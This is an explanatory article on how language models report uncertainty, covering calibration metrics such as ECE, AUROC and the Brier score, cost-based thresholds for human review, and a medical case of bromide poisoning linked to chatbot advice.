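# Why language models need trustworthy uncertainty reports in finance, medicine and education

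## What does it mean for a language model to report its uncertainty?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes replies to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them about symptoms, savings and homework. Some of the answers are wrong. An uncertainty report is any part of a model's output that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong. It can be a number ("70% sure"), a phrase ("probably, but check with a pharmacist") or a refusal to answer. Computer scientists mostly call this field uncertainty quantification. Much of its vocabulary comes from weather forecasting, where people have long had to judge how far to trust a stated probability.

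### Fluent text and false text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the request and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the patterns in its training text.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and only if it was known. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A model can learn spelling from examples because it follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. The model can therefore give a wrong date every time in correctly formatted, grammatical text, and a reader can't see the error just by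 looking at the answer.

Researchers call such an output a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) separate errors of fact from errors of faithfulness to what the user supplied. A chatbot makes an error of fact if it invents a clinical trial, and an error of faithfulness if it misquotes a blood-test result that the user has just pasted in.

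### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

A confidence score is the estimated chance that an answer is correct, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Scores are calibrated when they match accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers in its top confidence band, at an average of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them counted as right. A provisional regrading in the same audit reduced the number of wrong answers, but many confident errors remained. On the same material, Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated in its top band, with 94.5% stated confidence and 94.8% accuracy.

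Some current models are underconfident. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite records of land change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an average confidence of 0.71 on questions computed from the records, but got 95.9% of them right.

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *EarthRecord*, Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.84 despite being underconfident, while Gemini 3 Flash, which gave a confidence of 0.9 or more in 89.1% of its runs, reached 0.67. The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters in practice because an engineer with enough graded answers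 can correct poor calibration afterwards, for example by relabelling 0.71 as 0.96, but this keeps the scores in the same order and so doesn't improve discrimination.

Abstention means declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose stating that threshold in a test's instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when *p* exceeds 0.9. Deferral means passing a doubtful case to a person or another system. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the decision to defer must also account for the recipient's error rate, since there is no benefit in passing a question to someone who is wrong more often than the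 model.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

Methods differ first in how much access to the model they require. The access and cost entries below follow Lin and colleagues. The AUROC figures come from Kang and colleagues, who tested one or more methods of each type on LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model, with 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems.

| Source of the score | Access needed | Extra cost | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, mathematics |
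|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | Almost none | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | One full run per repeat | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Asking the model | Text only | Very little | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Classifier on internal states | The network's internal values | Little, after training | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The ranking can change with the model. On the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, asking the model directly scored 0.84 on trivia, slightly ahead of the agreement method. The classifier leads partly because it learns from labelled examples, which the other three methods in the table don't use. The choice of method also often depends on how much access users have to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods on medical consultations, and 16 of them needed access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with closed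 commercial systems.

A language model already computes token probabilities in order to write, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. But ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35 and twenty to 0.12, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. Taking the geometric mean, an average per token, brings both back to 0.9. A deeper problem is that these are probabilities of particular wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but its probability is split among them. Later training can also make the probabilities less well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning.

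Software measures agreement by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how many answers match. If seven out of ten answers name the same drug, the score is 0.7. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines this score as the size of the majority divided by the number of samples. Longer answers must first be grouped by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other. A method called semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

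Checking whether a model's answers agree does not catch a mistake that the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that recurs, in substance, in all 15 further samples. Such an error gets a perfect agreement score of 1. Reducing the randomness of sampling makes the problem worse, because it makes answers match whether or not they are true.

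A language model can be asked to state its confidence as a score or phrase, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This works with any chatbot, but the stated number is itself generated text and is often a round number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the average stated confidence was 88%, and 91.4% of the figures from models without step-by-step reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. The figures can also violate the laws of probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected a confidence for each of four mutually exclusive options, which should sum to 100%. Averaged across models, the sums ranged from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the answer was presented as the user's or the model's own.

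The way a model is asked to report its uncertainty affects how certain it claims to be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for doubt. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when asked to answer in words, 27% when asked to choose whether to abstain, and 80% when asked for a number. Numbers were the least reliable of the three in this experiment, although a number looks more exact than "I'm fairly sure".

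The remaining method uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the layers of its network produce as it processes text. Researchers collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a small classifier, or probe, to tell the two apart. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this for programming tasks, using only the state at the end of the request, before the model had written anything. The probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based only on the request's length. The hidden states can also come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs the finished text through a second, open "observer" model and reads the states there, although each probe works only with the observer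 it was fitted to.

Such probes may fail on data unlike their training data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors on a popular collection of three kinds of task. In one kind, which turns structured data into prose, 86% of one model's answers contained hallucinations, far more than in the other two. A rule that used only the task type, flagging every answer of that kind, scored an AUROC of 0.71, close to a leading detector's 0.73. When the researchers trained simple probes on this collection and tested them on another, the AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.51, which is about chance. A hospital or bank buying such a detector would want to see it tested on its own kind of question.

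### Measuring calibration: ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence. The evaluator sorts *N* answers into groups, often ten equal slices of the scale from 0 to 1, and computes

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where the sum runs over the groups and *n* is the number of answers in each. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 50 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. On average the stated confidence misses the accuracy by 15 percentage points.

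An ECE of 0.15 could equally come from an underconfident model, because the formula takes absolute values. ECE also depends on how the evaluator divides the confidence scale into bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method scores best.

A more serious gap appears when a model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence. All its answers fall in one group, where confidence matches accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But right and wrong answers get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't help a user decide which answers to check. Real models come close to this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study in which six models had to match answers to the ages of the people who wrote them, found that DeepSeek V4's stated confidence hardly moved from its average of 88 out of 100. The scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5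 and the older GPT-4o were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, because they tended to be higher on wrong answers.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out why it works. Take a group of answers with confidence *p*, of which a share *q* are right. The average penalty in the group is

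*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the calibration gap, squared. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is small when the group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which is what a discriminating score brings about. Summing over the groups and rearranging gives

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability here is the average squared gap, so lower is better. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy *a*. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), which depends only on how often the model is right.

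The model that always gives 80% is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose another model with the same overall accuracy gives half its answers at 95% confidence and half at 65%, and is right at exactly those rates. Its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, which lowers the Brier score to about 0.14 and raises the AUROC to 0.73 but leaves the ECE at zero.

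The Brier score can mislead when models differ in accuracy, because accuracy affects the score through its uncertainty term. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes a LLaMA-3 model whose ability in Chinese had collapsed. Chinese had the worst ECE of all the languages tested but nearly the best Brier score among those other than English, because low confidence on mostly wrong answers receives only a small penalty. An evaluation that reports accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together is much harder to misread than one that reports a single figure.

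### Three kinds of doubt

A model may give a confidence score of 0.5 for different reasons. It may not have learned a known answer from its training text. The question may leave out necessary information, as when a user asks for "the right dose" without specifying the drug or the patient's age. Or the question may be one that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a share price will rise tomorrow.

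Statisticians call doubt from missing knowledge epistemic and doubt from chance in the world aleatoric. The standard way to tell them apart is to imagine many models that each fit the same data reasonably well. If every model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, they agree, and the doubt comes from chance. Suppose instead that half of them give a 100% probability that a drug is safe in pregnancy and half give 0%. The average is again 50%, but all of the doubt comes from disagreement, and better data would remove it. Total entropy (a measure of spread) equals the average entropy within the models plus a term for the disagreement between them. A deployed language model is a single model, as Lin and colleagues observe, so there is no disagreement to measure, and researchers cannot tell missing knowledge from chance unless they find a substitute for it.

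A model should respond differently to different kinds of doubt. If it lacks knowledge, it should look something up, abstain or defer. If the question lacks information, it should ask the user. If nobody can know the answer yet, the honest output is a probability, which can be judged once the outcome is known. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models' forecasts with what then happened, using the same ECE formula with "the event occurred" in place of "the answer was right".

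Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Don't You Know?* that existing methods handle the mixture badly. They wrote 539 sets of three questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one was missing the details needed to answer it. They ran sixteen methods on five models, and all the methods did best on the questions with a single right answer.

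Questions with several right answers made the scores too low. If four answers are equally good, each can receive a probability of only a quarter, and repeated answers differ although none is wrong. Ambiguous questions made the scores too high because the models seldom asked what the user meant and instead answered one reading consistently. Asking the model for its confidence was the method that worsened most when questions had several right answers. Its average fell from 0.61 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is ideal. The test used chat models without extended reasoning, so newer systems may handle vague questions better.

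Sometimes an answer is doubtful but no uncertainty score reflects it. Kang and colleagues give the example of how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. A model without access to current sources gives the figure from its training data, and its confidence stays the same as the true number changes. Its information about tax thresholds and drug guidance goes out of date in the same way.

### Groups of answers and single answers

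Calibration describes groups of answers rather than individual ones. An answer is either right or wrong, so a single outcome cannot show whether 80% was the correct confidence to attach to it. Evaluators therefore have to pool answers with similar confidence scores, as *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) explains. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) formally states that a calibrated confidence equals the average probability within the group to which a case belongs.

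Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can therefore give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because they group days differently. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses this example and a medical one. A predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over the whole population but wrong for patients with a particular history, if those patients are too few to move the average.

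A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about a particular group. In a made-up example, a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, 900 about patients with common histories and 100 about patients with a rare one. If it is right 83% of the time for the common histories and 53% for the rare one, it is right 800 times in all, so its calibration is perfect overall. But a patient with the rare history still sees "80%" beside an answer that is little better than a coin toss. A stricter standard, multicalibration, also requires the scores to be calibrated within each of a list of subgroups, though someone has to choose the subgroups and find enough data for each. Averaging can also hide errors concentrated late in a conversation, unless the evaluator measures calibration turn by turn.

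*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that good calibration in the past gives some reason to expect a small error on a single new prediction, and that we need to justify a policy for acting on predictions more than any single action. For example, a clinic could defend a rule that a doctor checks every answer below 90% confidence by counting the mistakes that got through, but it could not defend leaving a particular answer unchecked by pointing to its 93% confidence.

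## Why does a confidence report matter more when mistakes are costly?

Papers on calibration often begin with the harm that wrong answers can cause. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that people increasingly use language models in finance, healthcare and education, and that the models still give hallucinated or misleading answers. They present calibrated confidence as a promising way to tell which answers deserve trust, then examine how calibration changes during a conversation. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) point out that users may unknowingly act on a wrong answer if nothing marks it as doubtful.

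High stakes alone don't establish the need for an uncertainty report, and these openings leave out the rest of the argument. A wrong release date for a film is just as wrong as a wrong drug dose, and a confidence score of 0.7 means the same thing for both. The argument needs several further premises, which support the conclusion only within limits.

### The premises

A confidence report matters more when an error would do much more harm than the trouble of checking. A pharmacist can confirm a dose in a few minutes, while the wrong dose may put someone in hospital. The harm also depends on how people use the answer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a way to judge software that reads invoices and bank statements, and gives the example of a date. A wrong date is a moderate problem in a search index, but may be a legal problem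 if it sets a filing deadline.

The argument also assumes that users can't judge the answer for themselves. Someone who could see that a dose was wrong wouldn't need a confidence score. But people usually ask because they don't know, and fluent text gives them no sign of an error, as with the invented birthdays described earlier.

An error is more serious when its harm is hard to undo. If a clerk can reverse a mistaken payment the next morning, little is lost beyond the clerk's time. According to Lonkar, the loss depends partly on how reversible the error is and how likely someone is to detect it.

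The last premise is that someone is accountable, because otherwise the person who decides whether to check an answer may not bear the cost of a mistake. Suppose an error costs 400, but the firm running a chatbot loses only 20 and its customer loses the rest. If a review also costs 20, the firm never gains by reviewing, however doubtful the answer is. A doctor or adviser who must answer for the outcome has a reason to count the full 400.

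### When is a check worth its price?

Let *q* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review, and assume for now that a review catches every error. Using the answer without review costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*. Skipping the review is therefore cheaper when (1 − *q*)*L* < *c*, which rearranges to

*q* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

The confidence a user needs before acting without review depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, the user should skip it only above 95% confidence, and if it costs a hundredth as much, only above 99%. An answer at 97% would therefore need review only in the second case. So when mistakes are costly, confidence reports must be accurate near the top of the scale, where many models' reports are crudest. A model that reports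 only multiples of five can't express anything between 95% and 100%, and a phrase like "fairly sure" could mean a confidence above or below the threshold.

The rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it, and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off. Under this model, as restated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the system should abstain when its expected loss exceeds the penalty for rejecting. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for an error penalty of 1 and a rejection penalty of *c*, which is to reject when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − *c*.

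In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. Similarly, someone using a language model can discard an answer, check it, or use it unchecked, and discarding a very doubtful answer may be better than checking it.

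Weather forecasters use the rule above to decide when to take precautions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise acting when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. For a language model, a wrong answer takes the place of bad weather, and the precaution is a review. The 0.9 threshold in the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, follows from the same rule.

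This assumes that someone can put a number on *L*, which is awkward when the loss is a person's health. Palmer and Richardson explicitly make this assumption and count human suffering among the losses. Franc and colleagues offer two alternatives. An organisation can set the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted answers and accept as many as possible, or set the share of answers it must accept and minimise the errors among them. They prove that a cut-off on expected loss solves both problems, as it does Chow's. The organisation still has to choose the error rate or the share, but it no longer has to express harm and reviewers' time in the same unit.

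A system that can make different kinds of mistakes may need more than one confidence threshold. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, shows that when missing an event is worse than raising a false alarm, the threshold must depend on which mistake the system risks making. By the same logic, a chatbot should need more confidence to tell someone that a symptom can wait than to tell them to see a doctor.

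### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Reviewing an answer costs 20 and catches any error, while an error that gets through costs 400. On average, a review saves money when the answer's probability of being right is below 1 − 20/400, or 95%.

| Report | What the user does | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the user trusts every answer | Reviews nothing | 100 | 40,000 |
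| None, but the user knows that 90% are right | Reviews everything | 0 | 20,000 |
| 90% on every answer | Reviews everything | 0 | 20,000 |
| 99% on 800 answers, 54% on 200, calibrated | Reviews the 200 | 8 | 7,200 |
| 99% on every answer | Reviews nothing | 100 | 40,000 |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are wrong | Reviews the 100 wrong ones | 0 | 2,000 |

With the calibrated report that splits the answers into two groups, reviews cost 4,000 and errors cost 3,200, since 1% of the 800 unreviewed answers are wrong. The total is 12,800 less than the cost of reviewing everything. A report that gives every answer 90% confidence saves nothing, even though it is also calibrated.

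The split in this example is optimistic because it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90, slightly better than any method described in the previous section.

For a user who knows the model's average accuracy, a report of 99% confidence in every answer is worse than no report. Without the report, that user would have reviewed every answer and paid 20,000. If they believe it, they skip the reviews and pay 40,000. A user who would have trusted every answer anyway is no worse off.

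Medical risk scores carry the same danger. Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that a score that underestimates risk can do worse than treating everyone, and one that overestimates it can do worse than treating no one. Calibrated scores do at least as well as both blanket policies in expectation. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues count miscalibration as clinically harmful even when the score beats both policies, if correcting it would bring a meaningful improvement.

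Hoessly's analysis also shows that withholding treatment from patients below a risk threshold is better than treating everyone exactly when the observed rate of disease among those patients is below the threshold. Similarly, skipping some reviews is better than reviewing every answer if the error rate among the unreviewed answers is below *c*/*L*, here 5%. That rate is 1% with the calibrated report and 10% with the false one. An organisation can estimate the rate by checking a random sample of the unreviewed answers, without trusting the model's scores.

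Relabelling the confidence scores can undo some of this damage. Suppose the model had given 99.9% confidence to the 800 answers and 97% to the 200. The user would have reviewed none of the answers and paid 40,000. Relabelling 97% as 54% would bring the cost back to 7,200.

### How the value changes with the stakes

The calibrated report in the example doesn't become steadily more useful as errors become more expensive. The table below changes only the cost of an error, keeping the same 1,000 answers and review cost. Its last column shows the extra cost, compared with the cheapest policy without a report, if the model falsely claims 99.9% confidence in every answer and the user believes it.

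| Cost of an error | Threshold | Cheapest policy without a report | Cost with the calibrated report | Saving | Extra cost of false 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Review nothing: 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 90% | Either: 20,000 | 5,600 | 14,400 | 0 |
| 400 | 95% | Review all: 20,000 | 7,200 | 12,800 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 98% | Review all: 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | Review all: 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 980,000 |

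When an error costs 10, no answer is worth reviewing, because even a certain error costs less than the review. The report saves the most when an error costs 200, where a user who knows only the average accuracy has no reason to prefer reviewing everything to reviewing nothing. The saving falls to zero at 2,000, where the confidence threshold for skipping review is 99%. At 10,000, even the 99% answers need a review, so the user reviews everything with or without the report. But the damage from false confidence keeps growing with the cost of an error, so an overconfident report can be ruinous at very high stakes.

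Palmer and Richardson found a similar pattern in real forecasts of summer rain in Europe. They compared a single forecast, which predicts either rain or no rain, with an ensemble of forecasts, which gives a probability. For users whose precautions were either very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, the single forecast was worth less than knowing how often it usually rains. The ensemble was useful over a much wider range of costs. An answer without a confidence score resembles the single forecast. Palmer and Richardson also note the meteorologist Allan Murphy's result that the average value of a probability forecast, taken over all ratios of cost to loss, equals its Brier skill score, which is the Brier score rescaled against a baseline. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable summary for a model whose users face many different stakes, but it is less useful for a hospital that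 knows its own stakes.

A report's value thus depends on the stakes, the cost of review and how well the report separates right answers from wrong ones. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the highest review cost at which sending ambiguous cases to experts is still worthwhile. If an error costs 400, a review is worth up to 184 for an answer with 54% confidence, but only up to 4 for one with 99% confidence.

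### When people can't review everything

The report is useless at an error cost of 10,000 only if someone can review all 1,000 answers. Suppose the staff have time for only 200. With the calibrated report, they can review the 200 doubtful answers, which contain 92 of the 100 errors, whereas a random 200 would contain about 20. The total cost is 84,000 with the report and about 804,000 without it. When reviewers are scarce, an uncertainty report can therefore be most valuable at the same high error costs where it would be redundant under the simple rule.

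Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that this shortage is common, and that reviewers should consider more than the risk of error when choosing which answers to check first. They rank answers by review value, which is the risk of error multiplied by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could fix it, divided by the cost of the review. In a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, reviewers could examine 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But after repairs, 88% of all the wrong answers remained when ranked by risk, compared with 72% when ranked by review value, because the latter chose more errors that the evidence could correct. The researchers planted the errors and used a rule to decide which were repairable, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real work. Their ranking also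 left more of the severe errors in place, because those were often hard to repair. A hospital might well prefer a reviewer to block a dangerous answer even if nobody can correct it.

Reviewers also miss errors, which lowers the threshold. If a reviewed answer still has probability *r* of being wrong, Lonkar's version of the rule is to review only when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

If *r*, the share of answers still wrong after review, is 2% and an error costs 10,000, the confidence needed to accept an answer without review falls from 99.8% to 97.8%. The user should now accept answers with 99% confidence unreviewed, because they contain fewer errors than would remain after review. This assumes that *r* is the same for every answer, but a reviewer who never changes a right answer to a wrong one would probably leave fewer than 2% of the easy answers wrong.

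### How well do current reports separate the cases?

Most measured confidence reports are less sharp than the one in the example. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested a method for estimating the confidence of commercial-style "black-box" models, whose internals users can't see. If the user accepted 90% accuracy among unreviewed answers, between 27% and 35% of answers could go out without review. Skipping those reviews is worthwhile only when an error costs less than ten times as much as a review. Reviewers who started with the least confident answers had to examine 79% of all answers to reach 95% accuracy overall.

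*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested a method in which a model checks its own answer before giving it. Averaged over eleven models, the method withheld 12.3% of answers and reduced the number of wrong ones by 32.1%, or 4.2 percentage points. That is roughly one wrong answer avoided for every three withheld, since some of the withheld answers were right. By the threshold rule, withholding is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least three times as bad as a withheld one, which is more plausible for medical advice than for film trivia.

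Recalibrating the confidence scores may bring only a modest further gain. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer, so accepting every answer from its model gives an average penalty of 0.306 per item. Applying a cut-off to recalibrated scores reduced the penalty by at most 0.028 per item compared with applying one to the original scores.

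Results on exams are more favourable. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, models were more than 90% accurate on the answers they marked as least uncertain, and accuracy fell steadily as their stated uncertainty rose. The paper concludes that such confidence enables reliable deployment in risk-sensitive applications. Whether 90% is enough depends on *c*/*L*, and it is far too low when an error costs a hundred times as much as a review.

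### Who should apply the threshold?

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, can decide when to abstain if they are told the penalty for an error. The scoring gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, with a stated penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, but the models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose.

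Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved every model's score at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a system would get if it never answered. The stated confidence was too high, so even a correct rule let through too many wrong answers, as happens with the false report in the worked example.

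*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that an evaluator can easily mistake a model's obedience to an instruction for judgement about when to answer. In small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the number. Larger models may do better. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models that abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% the models still scored worse than if they had never answered.

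For now, it is safer for the person or organisation that knows the costs to set the cut-off outside the model. They also need to calibrate the scores on the kind of question they will ask. When Moon calibrated scores on one trivia collection and used them on another, the external cut-off at 75% did worse than letting the models answer "I abstain".

### Will more accurate models make reports unnecessary?

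Greater accuracy can reduce the savings from a confidence report without eliminating them. If 990 of the 1,000 answers are right and an error costs 400, the best blanket policy is to review nothing, which costs 4,000. Even a perfect report could then save only 3,800, compared with 18,000 when 900 were right.

But higher accuracy also makes it reasonable to use models where errors cost more. If each error costs 10,000, those ten errors would cost 100,000, so a user without a report should still review everything, which costs 20,000. If a calibrated report puts 99.9% on 980 answers and 55% on the other 20, reviewing only the 20 lowers the total cost to about 10,200. At 90% accuracy, the earlier report was useless at these stakes because even its confident group fell short of the threshold for skipping review. Greater accuracy can therefore shift a report's value towards more serious decisions.

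Steyvers and colleagues instead regard some errors as unavoidable in a system that works with probabilities and compressed knowledge. For them, the problem is how confidently models state those errors. Greater accuracy doesn't automatically fix that. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models tend to be worse calibrated than smaller ones after correcting for accuracy. Among the recent models in the previous section, Fable 5 was well calibrated at high confidence and GPT-5.6-sol was not.

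Anyone who wants to drop both confidence reports and reviews also has to show that the model is accurate enough on the answers that matter. An overall score can't show this. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average of several scores, one system can score higher than another overall but do worse on the critical part, such as reading the amounts on an invoice.

A short record without errors also doesn't prove that a model is safe. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Lonkar calculates that an evaluator needs about 2,995 answers without an error to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence. For the 99.8% threshold in the example, the same formula gives about 1,500. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, so a thousand invoices from one supplier's template are much weaker evidence than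 a thousand from different suppliers.

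## What goes wrong in medicine when a model is confidently mistaken?

Many people now ask a chatbot about a symptom before speaking to anyone who could correct the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' medical advice to the public, cites a poll by the health research group KFF in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

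A confident mistake hurts someone only if the model is wrong, it sounds sure, and the person acts on what it wrote. Researchers mostly observe these steps separately. Case reports document harm but rarely include what the chatbot wrote. Tests on written cases count errors but involve no real patients. Calibration studies compare stated confidence with accuracy, usually on exam questions.

In a study described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 the kind of incomplete descriptions people write when they try to diagnose themselves. Expert and lay judges both accepted only 31% of its 94 answers. The study didn't measure how often anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late, so the review treats it as evidence of misleading output, not of clinical harm.

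### A poisoning without a transcript

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood seemed to contain far too much chloride, but the laboratory's method counts bromide as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

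Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a patient with bromism in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. As he recovered, he told them that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt for three months with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable two weeks after he left.

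The doctors never had access to the man's conversation with ChatGPT, and nobody has published it. The man said he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

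The case is therefore good evidence of harm and fair evidence that a chatbot contributed to it, but it can't show how confident the chatbot sounded. A confidence score might not have helped anyway. If the man asked only what can replace chloride, a well-calibrated model could have given bromide a high score, because it is a correct answer for some chemical purposes. Like the ambiguous questions that Goloburda and colleagues tested, that question leaves out necessary information, in this case the purpose. The useful response would have been to ask whether he meant to eat the replacement.

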